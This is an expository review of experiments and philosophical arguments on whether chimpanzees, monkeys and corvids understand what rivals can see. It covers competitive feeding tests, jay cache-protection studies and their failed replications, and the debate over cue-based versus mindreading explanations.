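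Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli accepted that these results gave little support to the idea that subordinates feed at the edges. Six animals showed no reliable preference in any arrangement. They may not understand what rivals can see, or they may have had little reason to use that understanding. Some dominants did not mind a subordinate taking food as long as there was some for them too, and subordinates got both pieces on 18 per cent of trials.

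In 2007, two members of the original team and a colleague responded with a study of a different group of chimpanzees, at Leipzig Zoo. They argued that the layout of a room affects how intensely chimpanzees compete, and so whether it is useful to consider what a rival can see. The Louisiana room measured only 2.6 by 1.8 metres, and the pieces of food were 1.25 metres apart. At that distance, a subordinate may have a fair chance of grabbing both pieces, or a dominant may quickly reach either, so it matters less which piece the subordinate tries first.

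In Leipzig, the experimenters used a cage about 2.5 metres square, with upturned buckets as barriers. The buckets stood two metres apart and two metres from the subordinate's door. With this layout, subordinates again favoured the food the dominant could not see. The experimenters scored reaches from video. They answered the objection about scoring by counting only reaches that a subordinate made before the dominant had approached either bucket.

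Distance between the pieces cannot be the whole explanation, because Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli point out that chimpanzees in one of the 2000 experiments showed a preference when the pieces were only 50 centimetres apart. But in that experiment a wall also made the hidden piece harder for the rival to reach. The Leipzig result makes it unlikely that the original preference came from loose scoring. It also means that failing to find the preference in one room is poor evidence that chimpanzees cannot tell what rivals see.

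### Stealing from people

Chimpanzees also take a rival's view into account when the rival is a person. Hare et al. (2006) found that chimpanzees stole food from a human competitor more often when they could approach from behind an opaque barrier. Melis, Call and Tomasello (2006), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) conceal visual and auditory information from others*, put a person in a booth with a piece of food on each side. She could pull either piece out of a chimpanzee's reach. The chimpanzee could approach either side unseen but then had to reach through a tunnel, which was clear on one side and opaque on the other. The chimpanzees preferred the opaque tunnel.

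In Melis and colleagues' first experiment, the chimpanzee had to hide its own hand from a person, whereas in the contests between chimpanzees a barrier already hid the food and the subordinate only had to choose it. In their second experiment, the person looked away, and one of the tunnels made a noise when opened. The chimpanzees preferred the silent tunnel.

Chimpanzees did worse with noises that somebody else made. At Leipzig, an experimenter put down one piece of food with a bang and a rustle of plastic, where the dominant could hear but not see it, and another piece quietly. Eight subordinates did not avoid the noisy piece, although they could use the sound to find food for themselves. Chimpanzees may have learned that their own noises get them caught, without understanding what others can hear. But the Leipzig test was also harder because the subordinate had to remember what the dominant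 had heard.

Results from monkeys are mixed. Hare et al., in *Do capuchin monkeys know what conspecifics do and do not see*, tested dominant and subordinate capuchins in the same contest and found no good evidence that subordinates recognised what dominants could see. MacLean and Hare (2012) cite a study of rhesus monkeys by Flombaum and Santos (2005) as evidence of similar abilities outside the great apes. In that study, free-ranging monkeys on Cayo Santiago, an island off Puerto Rico, could each steal a grape from one of two people.

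In all six of Flombaum and Santos's experiments, the monkeys tended to steal from the person who could not see the grape. In the easiest comparison, one person had turned his back. In others, the two people differed only in where their eyes pointed, or in whether a small barrier covered the eyes or the mouth. Povinelli and Eddy's chimpanzees had begged indiscriminately when given similar choices, despite many more trials. This contrast supports the view that competition brings out abilities that begging does not, although the monkeys might have learned to be wary of visible eyes without understanding what seeing is.

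### What a cue-based explanation has to include

Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand others in terms of perceptions and goals, but found no evidence that chimpanzees understand false beliefs. The Open University's *Chimpanzees’ understanding of perception and knowledge* says that a behavioural rule might explain any one of the feeding experiments, but presents Call and Tomasello's case as resting on all of them together.

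If chimpanzees are following behavioral rules, those rules must be fairly sophisticated. A simple rule such as "turn where others are facing and look until something interesting appears" does not fit how they follow gaze. Call describes chimpanzees that moved to see behind a barrier when a person was looking there. Others ignored a distracting object on the way and kept following the person's gaze to the back of the cage. When chimpanzees looked up and found only the ceiling, they looked back at the person's face, as if to check where he was looking.

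Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli agree that chimpanzees use gaze in sophisticated ways, including the chimpanzees that showed no preference for hidden food. The dispute is over whether those animals think about seeing. On either view, chimpanzees can adjust their behavior to what is in a rival's line of sight, though they don't do so in every experimental setting. They can also do this from memory. In the 2001 experiment, the dominant was behind a closed door when the subordinate decided whether to go for the fruit, so the subordinate had to remember whether the dominant had been watching when the experimenter hid it.

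## Birds that hide food from onlookers, 2001–2021

Western scrub-jays, which belong to the crow family, cache food, burying it in scattered places and returning for it later. Their memory task is like that of the subordinate chimpanzees, but it lasts hours or days and involves food they have hidden themselves. Other jays pilfer these caches. A jay that sees another bury a worm can remember the spot and dig the worm up after the owner leaves, avoiding a fight.

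Re-caching, which means digging up buried food and burying it somewhere else, can protect a jay's food from a thief that saw the first burial. It works only if no other bird sees the second burial, and it is wasted effort if none saw the first. A jay should therefore re-cache in private, and mainly after burying food in front of other birds. According to Milius in *Science News*, the psychologist Nicola Clayton noticed jays doing this during her lunches in California.

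### Thieves and birds that had never stolen

Emery and Clayton (2016), in *An avian perspective on simulating other minds*, revisit an experiment they published in 2001. Each jay had 15 minutes with a bowl of wax-moth larvae and an ice-cube tray full of sand. A second jay sat in the next cage, and on some trials a towel blocked its view. Three hours later, the first jay got its tray back along with an unfamiliar one. It could dig up its larvae and either eat them or bury them again. No other bird watched this stage, so the jay could not have been reacting to an onlooker's gaze or posture at the time.

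Seven jays cached worms three times in private and three times in front of another bird in California, and did the same in Cambridge, England. After caching in private, they re-cached 6 per cent of the worms they dug up in California and 8 per cent in Cambridge. After caching in front of another bird, they re-cached 44 per cent in California and 28 per cent in Cambridge, mostly in new places. In a further test, the jays filled one tray in front of an onlooker and another in private, and later got both back together. They re-cached 45 per cent of the worms from the watched tray and 4 per cent from the private one, so recent company had not simply made them more inclined to re-cache everything.

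In an earlier experiment, all seven jays had watched another jay cache and then raided its tray. The experimenters now tested two more groups of seven. One group had watched other jays cache but had never raided a tray. These birds re-cached little, 10 per cent after caching in front of an onlooker and 6 per cent after caching in private. The other group had raided trays after hearing another jay cache but not seeing it. They re-cached 44 per cent after caching in front of an onlooker and 9 per cent after caching in private. Experience of stealing therefore seemed to lead the jays to re-cache after being watched.

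Emery and Clayton interpreted this as experience projection, which means using one's own past experience to predict what someone else will do. In their example, a person who was frightened by a toy snake in a box later stops a friend from opening it. Similarly, a jay that has stolen food might expect an onlooker to steal. Emery and Clayton argue that such predictions avoid the logical problem because they draw on the animal's memory of its own experience instead of on links between cues and behaviour. But the jay still needs some cue that an onlooker is present and has a clear view. It might also project only what thieves do, without thinking about what they know.

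This interpretation doesn't easily explain the behaviour of the birds that had stolen caches without seeing them made. Their thefts could have taught them that caches get stolen, but not that a thief can find a cache more easily after watching it being made. Yet they re-cached mainly when another bird had seen them caching. Emery and Clayton call this the most intriguing part of the result and leave it unresolved.

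The experiment did not teach the jays that re-caching helps, since they never got to retrieve the food they had moved. However, the evidence that thieves differ from other jays is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the experimenters compared watched and private caching within each group and did not report a direct test between groups. A significant effect in one group of seven jays and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the groups differ, although the gap here was large.

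### Which bird was watching

High-ranking scrub-jays often steal from lower-ranking ones, but the reverse never happens, as Sohn explains in a news report on the next major experiment. In *Food-Caching Western Scrub-Jays Keep Track of Who Was Watching When*, Dally, Emery and Clayton (2006) gave nine jays two trays, one close to a neighbour's cage and one farther away. The neighbour was dominant, subordinate or hidden behind a partition. The jays put about three quarters of their food in the far tray when the neighbour could see them, but had no preference in private. When they later recovered their food alone, they re-cached the largest share if a dominant bird had watched them hide it.

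In another test, a different bird watched each tray, and the jays' later re-caching depended on which onlooker had seen which tray. Clayton described the pattern in Science Update's *Bird Burglars* (2006). A jay that is alone moves its food once. If the original onlooker is still there, the jay moves the food several times, which may confuse the onlooker. If a new bird is there, the jay leaves the food where it is, because moving it would only show the newcomer where to look.

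Like the chimpanzees whose dominant rivals changed places, the jays had to connect an event with a particular individual. General wariness after hiding food near other birds would not produce this pattern. But a jay could remember which bird had been beside which tray without thinking that the bird *knew* anything. *Memory for what, where, when and who in nonhuman animals* notes that Dally and colleagues did not think their result required a humanlike theory of mind. They suggested that the jays might reason about future risk, or combine built-in tendencies with specialised learning.

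### A virtual bird under stress

The most detailed deflationary explanation came from a computer program. van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'*, proposed that jays re-cache because stress makes them want to cache more, and not because they want to protect particular items. Their "virtual bird" has a memory for places but no representation of what other birds see or know. It works as follows:

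1. It buries each worm in the most attractive site available. Sites it has already used are less attractive, as are sites near an onlooker, and random noise makes its choices inconsistent.
2. If an onlooker is present, the virtual bird sometimes digs a worm straight up again and re-caches it. This stands for the effect of stress. The program sets the odds at 0.8 with a dominant onlooker and 0.4 with a subordinate one.
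3. Every burial leaves a memory, which is stronger if the burial was recent or repeated. Digging up the worm does not erase the memory, so a bird that has moved many worms remembers burying food in places that are now empty.
4. In the later session, alone, it searches where its memories of burying food are strongest. Each search leaves a memory of success or failure.
5. When it finds a worm, it adds up the strength of its memories of failure in that tray, *F*, and of success, *S*. If *F*/(*F* + *S*) is greater than 0.6, it re-caches the worm.

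For example, if all the memories are equally strong, the bird re-caches with four failures and two successes (0.67) but not with three of each (0.5).

An onlooker therefore affects the later session only indirectly. Its presence makes the virtual bird move more worms at the start, which leaves more misleading memories and so causes more failed searches and more stress. When the bird re-caches in private, it has no record of whether it was watched or by whom.

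The virtual birds nevertheless reproduced the main results of both experiments. They re-cached more after caching with an onlooker than in private, including when they got both trays back together. They also re-cached more after caching with a dominant onlooker than with a subordinate one, and they re-cached a larger share of the worms from the tray nearer the onlooker. They had put fewer worms in that tray, so more of their searches there failed.

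This is an impressive range of results for one mechanism. Critics often complain that deflationary explanations need a new rule for every experiment, but van der Vaart and colleagues had to assume only one previously learned rule, to cache far from others. However, they tuned the program's rate of forgetting, noise and 0.6 threshold to match the birds. A good match shows that mindreading is unnecessary for these results, as they say, but it doesn't show how real jays produce them.

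The program also left out two of the most striking findings, that only thieves re-cached and that jays respond to particular onlookers. Van der Vaart and colleagues suggested that jays normally feel safe from a neighbour in a separate cage, but that thieves might have learned that people move trays between cages and so find the neighbour stressful. They also suggested that seeing the same onlooker again revives the stress of the earlier session. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers did not simulate either, and each adds an assumption to a theory whose main attraction is its simplicity.

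Even the model's starting assumption, that jays cache more when another bird watches, was uncertain. Emery and Clayton's jays had done so in California but not in Cambridge. Clark's nutcrackers, also in the crow family, cache less when other birds are present.

### Emptying the tray

The model made testable predictions. Jays that re-cache a lot in the second session should also have moved food a lot in the first. Jays should start re-caching only after several failed searches, and should re-cache proportionally more from emptier trays. Any source of stress should increase re-caching, even one unrelated to other birds, such as an experimenter secretly removing the food.

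Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested the last prediction with eight jays. Each bird hid up to 20 peanuts in a tray, and the experimenters removed them all. Thirty-five minutes later, the bird got the empty tray back, along with a new tray and 40 more peanuts. In the comparison trial, the bird had been given no food to hide in the returned tray, so finding it empty should not have been a surprise. The jays cached about the same number of new peanuts in both trials, but they avoided the robbed tray, which suggests that they had noticed the loss.

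In their other experiment, the jays hid peanut halves in a single tray during two sessions, one with an onlooker and one in private. The experimenters used small marks on the peanuts to identify which session each came from. The jays later retrieved a larger proportion of the peanuts they had hidden in front of the onlooker, and re-cached more of them. This is a serious problem for the virtual bird, because its stress applies to a whole tray and so wouldn't make it pick out the peanuts an onlooker saw and leave others close by.

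The statistical evidence was modest. Thom and Clayton used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction, because earlier studies had found the same effect. The result for retrieval was P = 0.031. A two-tailed test would give about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result for re-caching, P = 0.010, would be below the threshold in either test.

The robbed trays are weaker evidence against the stress account than the marked peanuts. Thom and Clayton counted how many new peanuts the jays cached, but the model was meant to explain why jays move food they have already cached. The model attributes both behaviors to the same drive, but a revised version could separate them, and Thom and Clayton acknowledged that stress might increase only re-caching. They also did not measure stress directly or count how often the jays moved each peanut during the first session.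 Their title is therefore too strong, although they gave good reason to doubt the original model.

Legg, Ostojić and Clayton (2016), in *Caching at a distance*, examined the broader suggestion that such behaviour is a by-product of something other than protecting food. They studied Eurasian jays, a related species, and concluded that caching far from an onlooker is probably a specific defence against theft. But this defence need not involve mindreading, since a jay could tend to hide food far from other birds, and benefit from it, without any idea of what those birds can see.

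### Eurasian jays and failed repetitions

Two studies had suggested that Eurasian jays adjust their caching to what an onlooker sees and wants. In *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) conceal caches from onlookers*, Legg and Clayton (2014) placed one tray behind a clear barrier and one behind an opaque barrier. The jays put a larger share of their food behind the opaque barrier when another jay was present than when they were alone.

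In *Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies*, Ostojić, Legg and colleagues (2017) let the onlooker eat its fill of one food, after which jays prefer to steal a different one. Sixteen cachers (nine scrub-jays and seven Eurasian jays) shifted towards hiding the food that the onlooker had just eaten. They did so even when they had not seen it eat, so they must have been able to use something in its behaviour while they cached. Ostojić and colleagues concluded that such a flexible defence may not require attributing a desire to the onlooker.

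Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021) combined the two designs in *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches*. If jays consider both what an onlooker sees and what it wants, they should be most careful to hide food out of the onlooker's sight when the onlooker wants that food. In the first experiment, the median jay put 17 per cent of its food behind the opaque barrier when the onlooker wanted that food, and 50 per cent when the onlooker had already eaten plenty of it. The difference was in the opposite direction to the prediction, but it was not significant. In the second experiment, the jays had one tray and a choice of two foods, and again did not choose as predicted.

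The researchers then tried to reproduce the original effects. In both a short version of the barrier experiment and a full repetition, they found no significant preference for the opaque barrier in front of an onlooker. In the full repetition, the median share hidden behind it was 50 per cent with an onlooker and 44 per cent without. A fifth experiment did not reproduce the effect of the onlooker's desire, with or without a clear barrier in front of the tray. Across the five experiments, four of the seven main comparisons went in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

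These experiments took place in the same laboratory as the originals, with many of the same birds. Amodio and colleagues offer two main explanations. The jays were about five years older and had taken part in many caching experiments, where they usually found their food untouched, so they may have learned that onlookers in the next compartment are harmless. It is hard to tell whether the jays were unable to protect their food from onlookers or had no reason to, and the same problem arises with the chimpanzees that showed no preference for hidden food.

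The other explanation is that the experiments were too small. Each provided usable proportions from only seven birds. With so few, a two-tailed version of the main test is significant only if all seven birds lean the same way, or if six do and the exception's difference is one of the two smallest. A real but moderate tendency would usually go undetected.

Small samples also weaken the earlier positive findings. When a small experiment reaches significance, chance has often made the effect look larger than it is. If researchers publish those experiments but not the failures, the published record will exaggerate the effect. Amodio and colleagues know of one further attempt to repeat the desire experiment, which also failed and remained unpublished. Zeiträg and Jacobs (2021), in *The elusive perspective of a food thief*, add that a preference for positive results discourages researchers from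 trying risky experiments.

Other findings about these birds have been reproduced. Male Eurasian jays choose food for their mates according to what the female has recently eaten, and later studies found this again in the same males. Thom and Clayton reproduced re-caching by scrub-jays, which Amodio and colleagues did not test. The claim about thieves has weaker support, because it depends on differences between groups of seven birds and Thom and Clayton did not compare thieves with other jays. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a 2025 review, still presents it as established.

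Independent replication would help most, but no other laboratory in the world kept Eurasian jays when Amodio and colleagues published their results.

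## The objection that cues explain everything, 2003–2018

In 1996, Povinelli and Eddy believed that good experiments could reveal what chimpanzees understand about seeing, and their own begging tests suggested that chimpanzees understand little. Later results suggested they understand more. Besides the feeding contests, Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, cites a 2004 study in which Kaminski, Call and Tomasello changed the begging test so that each chimpanzee faced one person at a time. The chimpanzees no longer had to learn to choose between two people, which had taken hundreds of training trials, and they proved more sensitive to whether the person could see them.

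By then Povinelli had changed his objection. He and his colleagues now argued that the usual experiments could not show that an animal represents seeing, however well it performed. Povinelli and Vonk (2004) wrote in *We don't need a microscope to explore the chimpanzee's mind* that such results "cannot add a single bit of evidence in unique support" of the idea. This is the full form of the logical problem, and it applies to scrub-jays and monkeys as much as to chimpanzees.

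### The argument step by step

Povinelli and Vonk made the case in 2003, and Penn and Povinelli developed it in 2007. For seeing, the argument runs as follows:

1. No animal observes another's mental states directly. If a subordinate attributes seeing to her rival, she must do so on the basis of observable facts, such as where his eyes point and where the barrier stands.
2. The attribution helps her only if she also expects a rival who sees food to go for it.
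3. If she connects the observable facts with seeing, and seeing with going for the food, she already has what she needs to connect the observable facts directly with going for the food.
4. An experimenter can change what the rival sees only by changing some observable fact. An animal that makes only the direct connection will therefore choose as a mindreader would.
5. So her choices in these experiments are no evidence that she thinks about seeing rather than about the observable facts.

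A mindreader infers a mental state *m* from a situation *s* and uses it to predict a behaviour *b*, while a cue user predicts *b* directly from *s*.

If the argument is sound, it leaves open whether animals read minds. Penn and Povinelli went further and concluded that the evidence suggests all non-human animals reason only about what they can observe. Their conclusion needs the further premise that researchers should not credit a creature with reasoning about mental states if a lower-level explanation will do. Borg (2018) includes this premise in her version of the argument in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*. It appeals to parsimony and needs a separate defence.

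### What the sceptics grant

Penn and Povinelli wrote in 2009 that nobody had ever disputed that chimpanzees act as if they understand that others can see things. They also accept that following line of gaze in all the control conditions takes sophisticated thinking. In a later paper that Buckner quotes, they allow that animals can represent how cues are causally related and apply this knowledge flexibly to new cases.

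Their view is therefore quite different from behaviourism. Borg stresses that a cue user, as they describe it, can have general representations, draw inferences from them and form expectations about what others will do. Andrews (2005) points out that both sides also accept the evidence that chimpanzees can think in abstract categories, which comes from other tasks, such as judging whether things are the same or different.

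Penn and Povinelli deny that any of these abstractions is about a mental state. Povinelli's group suggests that primates in general evolved to exploit regularities in behaviour, and that only humans evolved a further ability to reinterpret those regularities in terms of minds. On this view, people find it hard to watch a chimpanzee without attributing a mind to it, which might explain why mindreading seems such a natural interpretation of the experiments.

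Penn and Povinelli's definition of mindreading is also fairly modest, since it does not require language or anything like the full adult human understanding of belief. An animal reads minds if it forms an inner variable that changes with another's mental state "in a generally reliable manner" and uses that variable to predict what the other will do.

Povinelli and Vonk explained in 2004 why even this modest ability would be hard to detect. An animal that interpreted behaviour in terms of mental states would still need a system for representing the behaviour. Nobody knows how much an animal could do with that system alone, so nobody knows which achievements would also require attributing mental states.

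### A test the sceptics would accept

Penn and Povinelli believed that experiments could address the question. Heyes had already proposed her test with goggles, and they suggested a competitive feeding test in stages. A subordinate animal would first learn how the contest works and how a dominant rival behaves in a limited set of conditions. The subordinate would then face new conditions, in which the rival had missed some or all of what happened to the food.

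Suppose, for instance, that a keeper puts a large treat in one container and a small treat in another. When the rival watches everything, he takes the large treat, so the subordinate learns to go for the small one. In the final stage, the keeper swaps the treats while the rival's door is shut. The rival should go to the container where he last saw the large treat, which now holds the small one. The subordinate should therefore go for the large treat, even though she has done well so far by leaving it to him.

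If she did this on the first trial, she could not be following a simple rule about which size of treat is safe. But Buckner reports that Lurz, who has a method for turning mindreading explanations into cue-based ones, found a logical problem with Penn and Povinelli's design too. In the example, the subordinate could expect a rival to go wherever the best food was when he last had an unobstructed line of gaze to it. She could use this rule to get the right answer after the swap without considering what the rival saw or believes. Lurz then proposed his own design, and Buckner found a cue-based explanation for that as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that sceptics have sometimes dismissed one another's experiments before anyone had run them.

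### Submentalising

Heyes also thinks that observable cues could explain the animals' success. In *Animal mindreading* (2014), she judges such explanations at least as likely as mindreading for all the recent results. But her own explanation, submentalising, differs from Penn and Povinelli's. She proposes that general processes such as attention and memory, which animals use to deal with objects as well as with each other, can produce behaviour that looks like mindreading.

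Borg illustrates the difference with an experiment by Samson and colleagues on human adults. Participants saw a picture of a room and judged how many dots were on its walls. In some pictures, a human figure faced two dots on one wall, with a third dot behind it. Participants took longer to judge that there were three dots in these pictures than when the room had no figure. They seemed unable to avoid working out what the figure could see, even though it was irrelevant to their task.

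Heyes found the same delay when an arrow replaced the figure. The participants presumably did not think the arrow could see. A simpler explanation is that both the figure and the arrow drew their attention to the dots on one side, which made it harder to count them all.

Submentalising in the dots experiment differs from cue use in Penn and Povinelli's sense, because the participants were only counting dots, not predicting what the figure would do. A cue user has learned something about how others behave, whereas a submentaliser may have no expectations about others. The virtual scrub-jay, which re-caches because of failed searches and stress, is closer to submentalising than to cue use. Borg adds that submentalising might explain the dots experiment without explaining how people predict one another's actions.

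Submentalising explanations are often easier to test. If an effect comes from attention, an inanimate object that draws attention in the same way should produce it too. Heyes recommends such controls, along with tests of species unlikely to read minds. She also wants experimenters to resume training animals on one set of cues before testing them on another, as in the knower–guesser test, because this can show which cues the animals use.

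Heyes also criticises the theory behind this research. Researchers first looked for an understanding of false belief, then for a human-like understanding of seeing and knowing, and now often ask whether animals have *any* understanding of either. Unless they explain what a lesser understanding would consist of, it is hard to design a test for it. Heyes later attributed apes' gaze in a false-belief test to submentalising, but insisted that this did not belittle the apes, since humans submentalise too, as the dots experiment suggests.

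### The same objection applied to people

One reply to the logical problem is that it would also cast doubt on mindreading in humans, who have to rely on cues too. Roche's *Povinelli's Problem and Introspection* describes a young child who correctly predicts that her dog will run after a bone across the yard. Her prediction does not show whether she thought that the dog saw the bone or whether she only noticed the dog's line of gaze.

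According to Borg, the objection applies readily to infants, who cannot say what they are thinking, and could also apply to adults whenever they do not mention mental states. For example, if Jill is in running clothes, out of breath and filling a glass at the tap, an onlooker can expect her to drink without thinking about her thirst. Borg acknowledges that Povinelli does not take the argument this far, and she herself thinks that people's reading of behaviour works only against a background of attributing mental states.

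Unlike chimpanzees, human adults can talk about what others see and believe. This is good evidence that they *can* read minds, so the objection does not cast doubt on human mindreading in general. But this ability does not show that they were reading Jill's mind when they predicted that she would drink.

Halina says the logical problem is the same as an older puzzle about science, which the philosopher Carl Hempel called the theoretician's dilemma. Scientists use unobservable things to connect observable causes with observable effects. If they succeed, they could in principle drop the unobservable things and state a law connecting the causes and effects directly. Hempel replied that being able to drop them is not a reason to do so.

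The parallel shows a problem with Penn and Povinelli's standard of evidence. They treat cue use as a null hypothesis, which researchers must reject before they have any evidence for mindreading. But according to the third step of their own argument, any animal that passes a test by mindreading also knows enough to pass it by cue use, so even a real mindreader would fail to provide the evidence they want. Halina argues that if cue use is to be a serious rival, sceptics should say which rules chimpanzees know and why it is plausible that they know them. She cites Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers's complaint that sceptics "predict" each new finding only after it has been discovered, by adding another rule.

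Halina (2015), *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, makes a related point. Suppose a runner weighs 50 kilograms on the same scale before and after a marathon, and the scale detects only changes of a kilogram or more. The readings are good evidence that she has not lost more than five kilograms, because the scale would have shown such a loss. They also fit the claim that she has not lost more than half a kilogram, but they are poor evidence for it, since the scale would have missed a loss of 700 grams. Halina thinks the animal experiments support mindreading in the way the readings support the first claim, because the experiments could have refuted the idea that chimpanzees know what others see. They are poor evidence that chimpanzees follow some rule or other, since they could hardly have refuted that idea.

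Halina accepts that chimpanzees might behave just like mindreaders for some other reason, but she thinks this unlikely given how many varied predictions of the mindreading hypothesis have succeeded. Her argument works better against an open-ended list of rules than against the specific proposal that chimpanzees track line of gaze. If that proposal were true, most of the experiments would still have come out as they did, so they are not a severe test of whether chimpanzees represent seeing rather than line of gaze.

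In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, Buckner accuses sceptics of comparing animals with an idealised human. He calls this mistake anthropofabulation, which combines taking humans as the standard with exaggerating how well they meet it. Penn and Povinelli have described the essence of theory of mind as explicit reasoning about a mental state's causal role across very different situations. Yet Povinelli has conceded that people do not rely on this ability for most of their everyday dealings with others.

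People fall short of such a standard even in subjects they have studied for years. Buckner cites an experiment in which undergraduates judged whether equations were valid. Irrelevant features, such as the spacing between symbols, affected their answers, even among students who did well on algebra tests. Few would conclude that these students had no idea what an equation is.

An animal can also be better off making some mistakes. If a subordinate could die by missing a dominant's anger, it makes sense for her to flee at weak signs of it, even though she will often flee for nothing. Frequent false alarms would not show that she has no representation of anger.

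Buckner's remedy comes from David Hume, who thought that one hypothesis should explain any mental operation that humans and animals share. Researchers dispute whether they share mindreading, so Buckner applies the principle to the standard of proof, arguing that researchers should be as sceptical about people as they are about chimpanzees. This does not show that chimpanzees meet a fair standard, and Buckner accepts that a fair standard might still separate humans from other animals.

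### Counting links

A sceptic can reply that cue use is still the simpler explanation of animals' behaviour. Comparative psychologists often appeal here to a rule from C. Lloyd Morgan, one of the founders of their field. Under this rule, known as Morgan's canon, they should not explain an animal's action by a higher psychological process if a lower one can fairly explain it.

Buckner distinguishes two readings of Morgan's canon. On the weaker reading, researchers should withhold judgement when a higher and a lower process both fit the results. On the stronger reading, which many psychologists follow in practice, they should assume the lower process until evidence rules it out. Penn and Povinelli's conclusion requires something like the stronger reading. It also requires cue use to be the lower process, which is doubtful when the animal has to reason abstractly about lines of gaze to use the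 cues.

Andrews, in *Snipping or Editing?*, contrasts two arguments from parsimony, one against animal mindreading and one for it. Povinelli and Vonk argue that a mindreader needs rules about behaviour anyway, so an explanation can leave out the mental state without losing anything. Defenders of animal mindreading reply that a single mental state can replace many separate rules.

The second argument owes much to Andrew Whiten, who had earlier worked with Byrne to collect records of deception. Whiten proposed that a mindreader uses an intervening variable, a single inner state that many cues feed into and that affects many behaviours. Suppose a chimpanzee has four cues that her rival cannot see her: his back is turned, his eyes are closed, a barrier is in the way or his door is shut. Any of these cues might lead her to take food she would otherwise leave, make a noise instead of gesturing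 when she wants his attention, and stop hiding what is in her hand.

If an animal uses four cues to guide three behaviours and links each cue separately to each behaviour, it needs 4 × 3 = 12 links. If all four cues feed into one variable that guides all three behaviours, the animal needs only 4 + 3 = 7. A fifth cue would add three links in the first case and one in the second.

Connecting *m* cues to *n* behaviours takes *m* × *n* links if each pair is linked separately, or *m* + *n* if the links go through a variable. With one cue and one behaviour, the variable requires two links instead of one. With two of each, both arrangements need four. The variable saves links only when the numbers are larger. This helps explain why sceptics do well when they discuss experiments one at a time, while defenders prefer to consider them all together.

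According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fletcher and Carruthers found that Penn and Povinelli needed at least nine rules to explain what chimpanzees had done in experiments by 2007, and that later experiments would require more. But the count depends on how one describes the rules. Lurz argues that a chimpanzee may perceive line of gaze as one relation, in which case a turned back, closed eyes and a barrier are different ways of breaking that relation rather than separate cues.

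Separate links and a shared variable also lead to different statistical predictions, so the choice between them need not rest on simplicity alone. If every cue affects behaviour only through the variable, then the probability of behaviour *b*, given the variable's value *v*, is the same whatever the cue *s*, or P(*b* | *v*, *s*) = P(*b* | *v*).

Here is an example with made-up numbers. Suppose the variable is either on, meaning roughly "he can't see", or off. The subordinate takes the food on 80 per cent of trials when it is on and 20 per cent when it is off. A turned back switches it on 90 per cent of the time, and a barrier 70 per cent. She will then take the food on 74 per cent of trials with a turned back and 62 per cent with a barrier. If researchers could pick out the trials on which the variable was on, they would find that she took the food on 80 per cent of them with either cue.

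Researchers cannot observe the variable directly, but they can measure how often behaviours occur together. Suppose the subordinate also makes a noise on 80 per cent of trials when the variable is on and 20 per cent when it is off. With a barrier in place, she shows each behaviour on 62 per cent of trials. If the links were separate and chance affected each independently, she would show both on about 38 per cent of trials (0.62 × 0.62). With a shared variable, she would show both on 46 per cent, because both are more likely when the variable is on.

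Detecting a difference of this size would take many trials, and other things, such as hunger or fear, could also make the two behaviours rise and fall together. A stronger test might be to teach the animal a new cue for one behaviour. If the cue feeds into a shared variable, it should affect the other behaviours straight away.

Even a clear result would show only that the animal has an intervening variable, not what the variable represents. A variable for "his line of gaze is blocked" would save as many links between cues and responses as one for "he can't see". Penn and Povinelli can therefore accept that chimpanzees have a shared variable, while claiming that they use "behavioral, rather than mental, intervening variables".

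Buckner uses an example to show how a variable of this kind can help predict behaviour. A Japanese colleague of his was learning to drive in Germany. In Japan, late at night, a flashing red light means stop and a flashing yellow light means the driver has right of way. In Germany he saw a driver slow down for a flashing yellow light at an empty crossroads, and realised that it must mean what flashing red means in Japan. He could then predict what other drivers would do at such crossroads. He had put two different-looking situations in the same category because they had the same consequences for behaviour, without needing to think about anyone's mental states.

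The philosopher Elliott Sober tried to support the mindreading hypothesis with model selection, statistical methods that weigh how well a model fits the data against how many adjustable parameters it has. A model with many parameters can fit chance patterns in the data and predict new cases badly. If a model with an intervening variable has fewer parameters, researchers have reason to expect it to predict better, so favoring it is more than a preference for simplicity.

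In *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models*, Clatterbuck (2015) argues that Sober's approach does not adequately answer the logical problem. She applies the same criteria to the models that chimpanzees use. Like a scientist with limited data, a chimpanzee trying to predict what her rivals will do may do better with a simpler model. Clatterbuck argues that this would give mindreaders an evolutionary advantage. However, in the example above, a chimpanzee whose variable stood for line of gaze would also need only seven links.

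### Seeing or the signs of seeing

Buckner thinks the remaining disagreement is mainly about what it takes to represent something, and calls this the semantic problem. The same difficulty arises with people's idea of a cow. People recognise cows by their looks, their moos and the smell of manure. If someone dressed a horse as a cow, played moos from a hidden loudspeaker and added the smell, most people would be fooled. Their idea of a cow is therefore tied more reliably to these signs than to cows. Yet few philosophers would say that people can think only about cow-like looks, sounds and smells.

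Anyone who holds that people represent cows has to explain how a mental state can be about a distant thing and not just its nearby signs. A sceptic about chimpanzees needs an explanation on which people represent cows but chimpanzees do not represent seeing. Penn and Povinelli's definition doesn't provide one, because line of gaze goes with seeing so regularly that a variable that tracked line of gaze would also vary reliably with seeing. They do not say how reliable the match must be, or in how many situations it must hold.

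On some theories of representation, what a mental state represents depends on its function. A rival's line of gaze matters to a subordinate chimpanzee because it indicates what he sees, which affects whether he will attack her for taking the food. If chimpanzees were blind and found things with their hands, it would not matter where their eyes pointed. On some of these theories, even a rigid detector of line of gaze could count as representing seeing. Buckner acknowledges that sceptics may find this answer too easy.

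He prefers a stricter test, adapted from the philosopher Fred Dretske, that depends on how the animal learns. An animal represents seeing if it can recognise when its present cues mislead it and adopt new ones because they are better signs of seeing. It should also be able to combine cues and use them in some situations other than the one where it learned them. It can make mistakes and may never learn many of the cues, as long as its changes bring it closer to tracking seeing. This would explain why the animal learned those particular cues, which a list of the cues cannot do.

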